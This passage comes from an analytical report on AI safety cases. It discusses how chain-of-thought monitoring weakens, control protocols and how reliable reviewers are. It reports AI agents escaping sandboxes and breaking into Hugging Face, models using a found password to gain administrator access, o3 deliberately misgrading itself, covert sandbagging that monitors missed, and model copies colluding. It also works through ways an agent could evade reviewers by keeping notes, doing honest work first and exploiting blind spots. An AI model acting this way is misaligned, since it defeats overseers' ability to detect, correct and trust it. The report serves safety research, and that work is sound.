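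OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some where it had to reply immediately with a number and so couldn't write out its working in the answer. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a version with reasoning switched off, but this is only a partial safeguard, because Astra sometimes writes little or no reasoning even when its length isn't limited.

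On easy tasks, written steps may never have carried much of the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan? (2026)* studies how far a model's internal state runs ahead of its written steps, and suggests that on tasks simple enough for a single step, the early internal state may already hold a coarse gist. A monitor reading the later steps would then be reading a possibly incomplete account of the reasoning.

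The design limit still holds for harder work. OpenAI asked models to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems, which took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens each, while working on a software job. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't carry out complex harmful reasoning of this kind undetected. The test was easier than real monitoring because the monitor was set to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a company's monitor would have no advance information about the agent's plans.

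A safety case therefore has to show that the harmful task is long enough that a model must write out its reasoning to do it. Models can apparently now do half an hour of competition mathematics without writing out their reasoning. Those problems are self-contained, though, and a model may be much worse at unwritten reasoning about a large body of unfamiliar code, which AISI did not measure.

### How informative the writing is

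*Chain-of-thought monitorability* is how well a monitor can use a model's written reasoning to infer what the model did. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

OpenAI measures this by having one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. For example, researchers add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of false cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of false ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

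| What the monitor can read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the drop in the first row came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. But in two of the tests, the gap remained even when both models wrote long chains of thought. In those cases, the researchers' change had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This could happen without any intention to deceive, and a monitor would still get the wrong explanation.

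The better score for actions is only partly good news. In some tests, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, OpenAI found that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation, not because it tried less hard to.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, says that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". It adds that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The first qualification does not explain the results in the table, because nobody told Astra to evade the monitor in those tests. The second is a trustworthiness argument, so OpenAI is relying more on Astra's conduct to make up for a weaker form of control.

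OpenAI also measures *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, while it solves a problem. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't change the form of its reasoning on request probably can't keep much out of it either. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In AISI's version of the test, the rate rose from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra, although control still weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

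Controllability measures what a model can do when asked, so a high score does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. But anyone making a control argument assumes the model will use whatever ability it has. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests without revealing that it was doing so, the monitors mostly missed the underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

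OpenAI does not know why controllability rose. It says the increase happened during reinforcement learning, and it is fairly confident that its training did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent. If monitorability keeps falling at this rate, the company expects to lose much of its confidence that current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside commentary, is more pessimistic and predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do its current job within a year.

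How well monitoring works also depends on what the reasoning contains and which model monitors it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the model's final answer than when an added condition shaped its intermediate steps. At OpenAI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other GPT-5.6 models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Some of that advantage came from instructions OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

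The company in the running example might not be able to read its agent's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of a model's reasoning developers show their customers. One of Anthropic's settings returns the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its consoles but does not send it in readable form to customers' own software. AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A developer's measurements of monitorability are therefore weak evidence of what a customer's monitor can catch.

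### Models that repeat layers internally

A *looped transformer*, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs each token through the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in without first turning it into text. A model with L layers that runs a block of k of them r times performs L + k(r − 1) steps per token. For example, a 100-layer model that runs a block of 20 layers five times performs 180 steps instead of 100.

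A small, fixed number of repeats raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to write to go further. If a model could repeat the block as often as a problem required, it would not need to write anything until it had the answer. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong financial reason to use them.

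At the start of September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues complained that the report had caused undue alarm. By Kahn's account, they did not deny the looping but said OpenAI had restricted it so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Some use of the method therefore seems confirmed. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later, but until outsiders know how many layers repeat and how many times, they cannot calculate how far the limit has moved.

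Astra still writes chains of thought. AISI found that people could generally understand them, although they are more compressed than those of its predecessors and contain more unclear phrases. AISI also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not account for the rise in controllability. That statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing, where extra depth would be most likely to help. OpenAI found that the two abilities had risen together but has not explained either increase. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about other developers copying the method and taking it further.

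### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring the company had expanded since the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity with its new monitors running. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

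The replay shows that the monitors can detect at least one serious incident early enough for people to intervene. OpenAI's misalignment monitors had not been running on the tests in July, so this is good evidence that switching them on would have helped. It does not show that the new monitors are better than the old ones would have been.

The replay is also weak evidence of how often the monitors would catch a different incident. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system, and a monitor that caught only a third of such incidents would have a one-in-three chance of passing a single replay. The large number of agents also made the test easier. If 100 agents misbehaved openly and the monitor had a 5% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others, it would detect at least one of them 99% of the time, but it would miss a single agent acting alone 95% of the time.

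Agents in a replayed incident cannot react to a new monitor, whereas OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote less when it knew a monitor was reading its reasoning. A replay of one incident also gives no rate of false alarms, which Diario TI reports prevent OpenAI from keeping round-the-clock alerts active for all its work. Diario TI also notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay, and that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

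A live case in September is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody had selected it in advance. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. But one success doesn't show how many similar events the monitors missed.

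Neither case shows how much the monitors depended on readable reasoning. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a system that also examines models' internal activity and tool use. OpenAI could measure how much the chain of thought helped by repeating the replay without it, but the difference might be small. According to its system card, a monitor could identify many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Breaking into another company's servers, for example, is hard to mistake for ordinary work. Readable reasoning matters more when an agent plants a flaw that looks like an honest bug, which the replay did not test.

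## How does the safety argument weaken as each weakness disappears?

A safety case usually relies on several weaknesses, so a developer who learns that a model has outgrown one has to work out what else in the case depended on it. Two sets of draft safety cases from late 2024 make this easier because they list their premises. Both are hypothetical, and both groups of researchers said that important parts of their arguments did not yet hold.

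### Where each weakness enters

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the risk from a scheming model as a product of three probabilities:

risk = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes unacceptable harm, if it schemes)

A safety case has to show that the product of the three factors is small. For a weak model, the first factor is close to zero, so the other two hardly matter. As the model improves, the first factor rises towards one and no longer keeps the product small. Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too young for a safety case to rest mainly on the second factor. That leaves the third factor, which an inability argument or a control argument can show to be small.

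An argument from safeguards needs further premises. The testers who play the attacker must be better than the model at getting around the safeguards, and they must want to find flaws. The safeguards also have to work for the whole deployment.

In November 2024, Anthropic published three sketches about an imagined model too capable for inability arguments to apply. The model might be able to sabotage its developer's work over many interactions, behave differently in tests than in use, and undermine any monitoring it takes part in.

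- In the interpretability sketch, the developer watches the model's internal activity for signs of deception or harmful plans and ends the session if a serious one appears. It never uses these signs in training, so the model gets no feedback that would teach it to suppress them.
- In the control sketch, the developer assumes that the model may be malicious. Weaker models that it trusts review the model's work, and it allows the model only in settings it has analyzed.
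- In the incentives sketch, the developer checks whether a round of training rewards deception. It sets up a model that deceives in between 10% and 90% of its answers, gives it private notes to reason in, and measures whether deception becomes rarer as training goes on. A good result would help to show that the model can serve as a monitor.

The weaknesses enter these arguments in different places.

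| Premise | Where it comes from | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Testers are better than the model at getting past the safeguards | Balesni and colleagues | Longer plans, subtler sabotage, memory of past reviews |
| Safeguards work as well at the end of the deployment as at the start | Balesni and colleagues | Persistent memory, or copies that share what they learn |
| The monitor does not help the agent | Both | Covert coordination |
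| Internal warning signs keep their meaning during long sessions | Anthropic's interpretability sketch | Longer working sessions |
| The model cannot tell realistic tests from real use | Anthropic's control sketch | Evaluation awareness |
| Written reasoning is at least as powerful as hidden reasoning | Anthropic's incentives sketch | Better reasoning without text |

Some of these premises look weaker than they did in 2024. For example, models can now do a good deal of mathematics without writing anything down, which casts doubt on the premise in the last row. Balesni and colleagues warned against relying on a model's lack of tools or access, because a highly autonomous model could obtain them without anyone intending it to. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they set up a message board.

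### A plan with twenty steps

Suppose the coding agent needs twenty separate changes to weaken the company's login system, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of recognizing each one as harmful. (All the figures for the coding agent are invented.) If *d* is the chance of detection at each step and *n* is the number of steps, the whole plan escapes notice with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*

provided that the reviewer's chances of catching each step are independent.

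| Agent | Steps | Detection per step | Chance that the plan escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| Better at planning | 5 | 10% | 59% |
| Better at concealment | 20 | 2% | 67% |
| Better at both | 5 | 2% | 90% |

A reviewer that catches only one harmful change in ten still stops the original plan 88% of the time, because the plan needs twenty changes and the reviewer checks each one. An agent that plans better may find a route that needs only five. An agent that is better at subtle sabotage may still need all twenty, but each looks more like ordinary work.

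Either improvement alone lets the plan escape more often than not, even though the reviewer is as good as before. If the agent had both improvements, the reviewer would have to recognize 34% of the agent's changes instead of 2% to bring the chance of escape back down to 12%. A developer that made its reviewer twice as good with each new model would still fall far behind.

The calculation also overstates the reviewer's reliability, because the reviewer's chances of catching each step are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the reviewer catches 20% of the steps in half of all possible plans, but has a blind spot for the other half and catches none. It still catches 10% of steps on average, but a twenty-step plan now escapes about 51% of the time, almost always because it falls in the blind spot. A developer that measured only the average would have expected 12%.

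In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) present a framework for safety cases about models that manipulate their developer's employees. It lists abilities that such manipulation requires, including strategic planning, situational awareness and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. But they warn that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so a developer cannot assume that a model is safe because it lacks one of these abilities. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still talk an employee into something in a single conversation. They therefore prefer direct tests of the harmful task and regard arguments from missing abilities as weaker support.

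### How memory changes the calculation

The twenty-step calculation holds the chance of detection constant. That makes sense for an agent that forgets each session, but an agent that keeps notes can learn which kinds of change the reviewer accepts.

Suppose the agent makes one of its twenty changes in each session, and its notes reduce the chance of detection by a fifth every time. The reviewer catches the first change with probability 10%, the second with 8%, the third with 6.4%, and the tenth with about 1.3%. All twenty changes then go undetected 60% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent without notes, although both agents start with the same 10% chance of being caught. A test that starts the agent with no notes would measure only that initial 10%.

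The reviewer is most likely to catch the agent early. In this example, the agent has a 71% chance of getting through the first five sessions undetected, and the remaining fifteen reduce that by only about 11 percentage points. An agent could avoid much of this early risk by doing honest work first. If it learned just as much about the reviewer from ten sessions of ordinary changes, and only then started the plan, the plan would go undetected about 95% of the time.

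How fast a real agent would learn is unknown, but a company can slow the learning by changing reviewers or saying less about why it rejected a change. Balesni and colleagues recommended keeping the details of safeguards secret and preventing a model from building up knowledge about them or sharing it with other copies. They also worried that people who review routine work for months without an incident become less vigilant. The agent's notes could be improving during those same months.

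### Safeguards that fail together

A company can respond to a weak reviewer by adding another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their failures are independent, only 1% of harmful changes get past both. This is the usual reason for having several layers of protection.

It breaks down when both safeguards rely on the same premise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the premise is false, and that both safeguards then fail. The chance that both miss a harmful change is

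0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

so this common-cause failure makes the combination about six times worse than it looked. A third safeguard that relied on the same premise would reduce the figure only to about 5.1%. Better evidence that halved the doubt about the premise would reduce it to 3.5% with no new safeguard at all.

In the running example, the shared premise could be that copies of a model will not help each other. Suppose the company has two copies of the agent's own model review every change. The copies make different random mistakes, so the second reviewer can catch some that the first misses. But if one reviewer would knowingly pass a harmful change from another copy, the second probably would too. If new evidence raised the company's estimate of the chance that the premise is false from 5% to 20%, the combined miss rate would rise to about 21%. Almost all the risk would then come from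 the premise being false, so the reviewers' performance on ordinary tests would hardly matter.

The control sketch tries to avoid this problem by using a weaker model as the monitor, whose probability of sabotage Anthropic treats as negligible. The safety argument then depends on the monitor's weakness instead of the agent's. The sketch also includes an optional safeguard called "sequestration", in which the developer runs the untrusted model separately on different parts of the same material and investigates when the answers disagree for no good reason. That could expose a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular cue. It would help less against copies that make the same harmful choice because they have the same habits.

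Balesni and colleagues use an example with hypothetical results to illustrate the choice of monitor. An AI company uses an agent to prepare training data for other models, and the agent might corrupt that data. In a simulation without safeguards, the agent succeeds in corrupting the data about half the time.

The company first has a weaker, trusted model review the agent's output and pass the most suspicious 0.5% to people, but this monitor misses subtle sabotage. The company then switches to a copy of the agent, which is better at spotting sabotage, but the testers control both copies and get them to cooperate. In the final version, the company adds *probes*, simple classifiers that check the agent's internal activity for signs of harmful intent. The probes are trained on different data from the monitor so that the probes and the monitor are less likely to fail together.

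In the final test, the automated safeguards miss 1% of attacks, and people fail to recognize 0.5% of those they receive. The two figures do not multiply, because people see only what the automated stage has flagged:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 1.495%

If people could have independently reviewed everything, only 0.005% of attacks would have passed, about 300 times fewer.

Half of the attacks that get past the safeguards then fail because of the agent's own mistakes, so the final risk is about 0.75%. If the agent stopped making those mistakes, the risk would double to about 1.5%, even with the same safeguards.

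The other hidden dependence is on the probes. The company accepts them partly because tests suggest that the agent cannot learn to evade probes it has not seen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this is wrong, and that a cooperating monitor and failed probes would then let every attack through. The risk becomes

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0075 ≈ 3.2%

or more than four times the accepted figure. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why it needs an estimate. Balesni and colleagues note that nobody had yet validated probes in the way their example requires.

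The safety argument also weakens if many copies can coordinate. The 0.75% is the chance that an attack succeeds before the company catches the agent and shuts it down. If 100 copies attacked at the same moment, each with an independent 0.75% chance, at least one would succeed about 53% of the time, and the shutdown would come too late to prevent it. In the example, the company would still investigate every dataset the agent had produced and might find the damage before anyone used the data. If the harm is irreversible, the calculation has to include the number of simultaneous attempts.

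### Do human attackers already cover these gains?

A defender of control could reply that a careful developer has already allowed for all of this. In the example, the testers are allowed to instruct and fine-tune both the agent and the monitor. They can give the agent a better plan than it would devise itself, and make copies cooperate when they might not have done so on their own. If the safeguards still hold, it doesn't matter if the model later learns to plan or cooperate, because the company has already tested the safeguards against an attacker that could do both.

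This is a good objection, and it applies to every calculation above that starts from what the agent can do today. A developer that used the attackers' results would begin with more pessimistic figures and would not have to revise them until the model became better than the attackers.

It is hard to know when a weakness has disappeared. Dassanayake and colleagues say that a control argument needs the testers' attacks to set an upper limit on what the model could do, and that this limit becomes difficult to justify once models are comparable to human experts. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues conceded that they knew of no reliable way to show that testers were more capable than the model, and could only give reasons why this was plausible at the time.

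The testers' advantages over the model depend heavily on the model's weaknesses. Testers can try again after a failure, whereas a model that fails will usually be caught. But a model that keeps notes can learn from ordinary rejected work, and copies that share information can learn from each other's failures. Testers also know the company's security procedures and can use tools such as a search engine. But a coding agent may find some of those procedures in the company's files, and developers often give agents search tools because customers want them. The testers' remaining advantage is that they can use weaker, trusted models as assistants, but these will help less as the capability gap between them and the agent grows.

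Models' weakness at manipulation may disappear early. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, did better than people in structured debates 64% of the time when it could tailor its arguments to a few demographic facts. In another study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade quiz-takers. Neither experiment resembles a long campaign against a trained employee, and the human persuaders were not necessarily experts. But both models were far weaker than those of 2026.

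Manipulation is also hard to test in practice. Researchers cannot ethically blackmail or bribe volunteers, so another AI system would probably have to play the victim. The developer would have to show that this system is at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. An inability argument can also require a lot of testing. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example threshold of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Reaching it would take about 4,600 independent attempts per task, even if the model never succeeded.

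Human attackers are still useful for testing safeguards after models catch up with them. If they get past the safeguards, the safeguards are inadequate whatever the model can do. But if they fail, the result covers only attackers up to their own level. That result also depends on how hard they tried, so Balesni and colleagues suggest paying testers partly for the flaws they find and not giving them shares in the company that wants to deploy the model.

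### Why Anthropic's rating moved from "very low" to "low"

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 very low. In September, it rated the risk for Claude Opus 5.5 low, which is one step worse. Although Opus 5.5 is the more capable model, Anthropic's documents attribute the change to something other than the model outgrowing one of the weaknesses.

| 2026 assessment | Rating of alignment risk |
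|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Very low |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Risk Report, August | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September | Low |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Low |

The June system card's summary initially gave the rating as "low", but Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the detailed assessment, so "low" was a mistake, not an earlier change in the rating. The wording for Opus 5 comes from thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. The Opus 5.5 system card says the risk "remains" low, as the August report set out, so Anthropic changed the rating before releasing Opus 5.5.

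In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It does not cite a new measurement of memory, coordination, sabotage or planning.

Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) describes incidents of this kind from the document Anthropic filed in October to list its shares. An outside partner had designed the evaluations, and a configuration error left a model connected to the internet. Four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems, in sessions with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It used a password it had found to become an administrator of someone else's system, collected more credentials and read a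 person's private information.

Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. If so, the incidents provide little evidence about how well models can act covertly. In these incidents, a restriction imposed on the models disappeared by accident while they were able to keep working for many hours, which was more dangerous than either condition alone would have been.

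They also explain how a rating can get worse while test results improve. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved Anthropic's best score so far on an automated audit of behavior across thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given. But a good audit score supports a low rating only if audits predict what models do elsewhere, and the incidents gave Anthropic reason to be less sure of its overall assessment. This resembles an increase in the 5% in the common-cause failure calculation.

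Model weakness is still important to the revised argument. The first main claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, partly supported by Anthropic's alignment assessment, is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated.

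As in the safety argument for Opus 4.6, these claims can fail together if the model is better at deception than Anthropic believes. Some of the evidence depends less on the model's ability to deceive, such as Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its study of how training produces misalignment. Anthropic lists two related limitations of its assessment: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and they could change suddenly with scale.

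A model's weaknesses can also keep its developer's mistakes from causing serious harm. During work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk "for a model at this capability level", but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. The same errors can therefore become dangerous as models improve.

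In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for the new rating as outside reviewers for METR. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the result as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

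The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but complains that small differences in such ratings are "a function of vibes". The wording records the direction of the change but doesn't show whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten. A company that gives Opus 5.5 a notebook, or lets its copies talk to each other, therefore has no starting figure for calculating how much the risk changes.

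## How would a developer learn that a weakness has gone?

A safety case changes only when somebody finds out that one of its premises is no longer true. Suppose the company in the running example tests whether its coding agent can carry out subtle sabotage, and the agent fails. The agent may be unable to hide a harmful change, but it may also have failed because the testers gave it poor tools, because it recognized the test and behaved differently, or because it underperformed on purpose.

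A success is much easier to interpret. Unless the test was faulty, an agent that hides a harmful change from a competent reviewer is able to do so. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is an even chance that the agent has this ability. An agent that has it would succeed in the test 60% of the time, and one that lacks it would never succeed. (All the figures for the coding agent are again invented.) One success settles the question. After one failure, the chance that the agent has the ability is still

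0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

Repeating the test helps only if a capable agent fails by chance. Ten failures in a row would then reduce the 29% to almost zero. But the 40% may instead be the chance that something blocks every attempt, such as a missing tool or an agent that always recognizes this test. In that case, the company would learn no more from ten failures than from one.

### Abilities the testers don't bring out

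Researchers use the term *elicitation* for bringing out a model's full ability. A better harness, more attempts or fine-tuning can turn a failure into a success on the same task, so a test result depends partly on how much effort the testers put in.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the claim that it could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR based its own confidence on evidence that arrived after the model's release, and asked for more early-warning indicators.

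Staff opinion is a poor substitute for a test. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

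### Models that recognize the test

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes work with OpenAI on a method of training models not to break rules secretly. It also reports that, in one experimental reinforcement learning run, the share of samples in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% for an early version to 20.6% for a late one. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so evaluation awareness can grow without anyone aiming for it.

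The researchers altered o3's reasoning and established that thinking about being evaluated made it less likely to act covertly. In one case, they asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself underperforming in an earlier test, and told it that it would not be deployed if the underperformance was discovered. The model sometimes graded honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. In rare cases, it believed the researchers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately gave the wrong grade.

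On its own, a recognition rate of 20.6% would distort a test of conduct only slightly. If a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real and never in those it recognizes as tests, testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 7.9%. At 90% recognition, they would measure 1%. However, the 20.6% includes only recognition that the model expressed in writing, and it may recognize some tests without mentioning it. Apollo Research also found that the models of 2025 often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly.

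Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion but is less exact. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Gemini 4 Argon's greater awareness of being evaluated fits this pattern.

For a control argument, whether the model recognizes a test matters less than how hard it tries. Testers who play the attacker often tell the model to get past the safeguards, which already reveals that it is in a test. They learn how strong the safeguards are only if the model tries as hard as it can.

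### Deliberate underperformance

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this check helped show that such underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results could be misleading.

METR's method depends on readable reasoning, which has since become less informative. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform secretly, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance. A company that used METR's method to show that its agent was bad at sabotage would therefore be relying on a second weakness, the agent's inability to hide its reasoning, and both weaknesses could disappear in the same release.

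The company can also check by fine-tuning, without reading anything. If it trains the agent on sabotage tasks and rewards success, an agent that has been holding back has to keep failing while the training pushes it to succeed. A score that jumps after very little training would suggest that the agent already had the ability. The company could also look for odd patterns, such as an agent that solves hard problems and fails easy ones, but honest models do this too. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", with leading systems solving expert-level questions while struggling to count the objects in a picture.

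### How quickly a measurement goes out of date

Even a perfect measurement describes only the model as it was when tested. A released model with fixed weights doesn't become more skilled by itself, though a new harness or a year of accumulated notes may make it more capable. Delay in testing matters most when a developer relies on an old result for a new model, or uses a new model internally before the tests are finished.

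Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *T* months. A measurement that is *m* months old then understates the current ability by a factor of

2^(*m*/*T*)

If the ability doubles every four months, slightly slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November, a three-month-old measurement understates it by a factor of about 1.7. If it doubles every two months, the factor is about 2.8.

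Three months is a realistic delay. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 on 19 May, according to its list of *Featured Research*, when part of the period it covered was already more than three months past. Google DeepMind relied in July on stealth results from February. If stealth had grown as fast as time horizons over those five months, the old results would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4. Nobody has shown that stealth grows at that rate, and the earlier Gemini results suggest that it can lag behind. But a developer that treats the old score as current is also making an assumption about growth, namely that there was none.

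### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that the pace of model improvement had changed. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

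The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. From October 2025, scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

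The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. METR also warns, according to Infobae, that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It estimates, with much uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI in research. If that is roughly right, better models shorten the time until the next improvement, and testing that was frequent enough last year may be too infrequent now.

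The table applies METR's range to a doubling time of four months.

| Pace of progress | Understatement after three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Three times as fast | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The lower rows are pessimistic because METR compared growth on an index rather than growth in time horizons, and because estimates of a four-month doubling time already include some of the faster period. Still, a developer that tests every six months would have to allow for an error of between threefold and twentyfold, which is too wide a range to plan around. Testing more often reduces both the error and the range.

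Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

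His argument is reasonable, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, which helps. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, even though the team saw far more of the evidence than the public can.

Public information was out of date too. A recent Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. A company that tested every three months could train two models between rounds of tests.

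### A new agent and an old monitor

A new model can also immediately make a monitor less reliable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent, much like the one in the running example. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the safety organization SaferAI and elsewhere, reconstructed the company from public documents and applied three methods that engineers in other dangerous industries use to find accidents in which no single part breaks.

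One hazard is that safeguards may not match what the deployed model can do. The sudden form of this has been called "model swap discontinuity". The company tunes its monitor to the current agent's behavior, then replaces the agent. Until someone retunes the monitor, it evaluates the new agent based on how the old one behaved.

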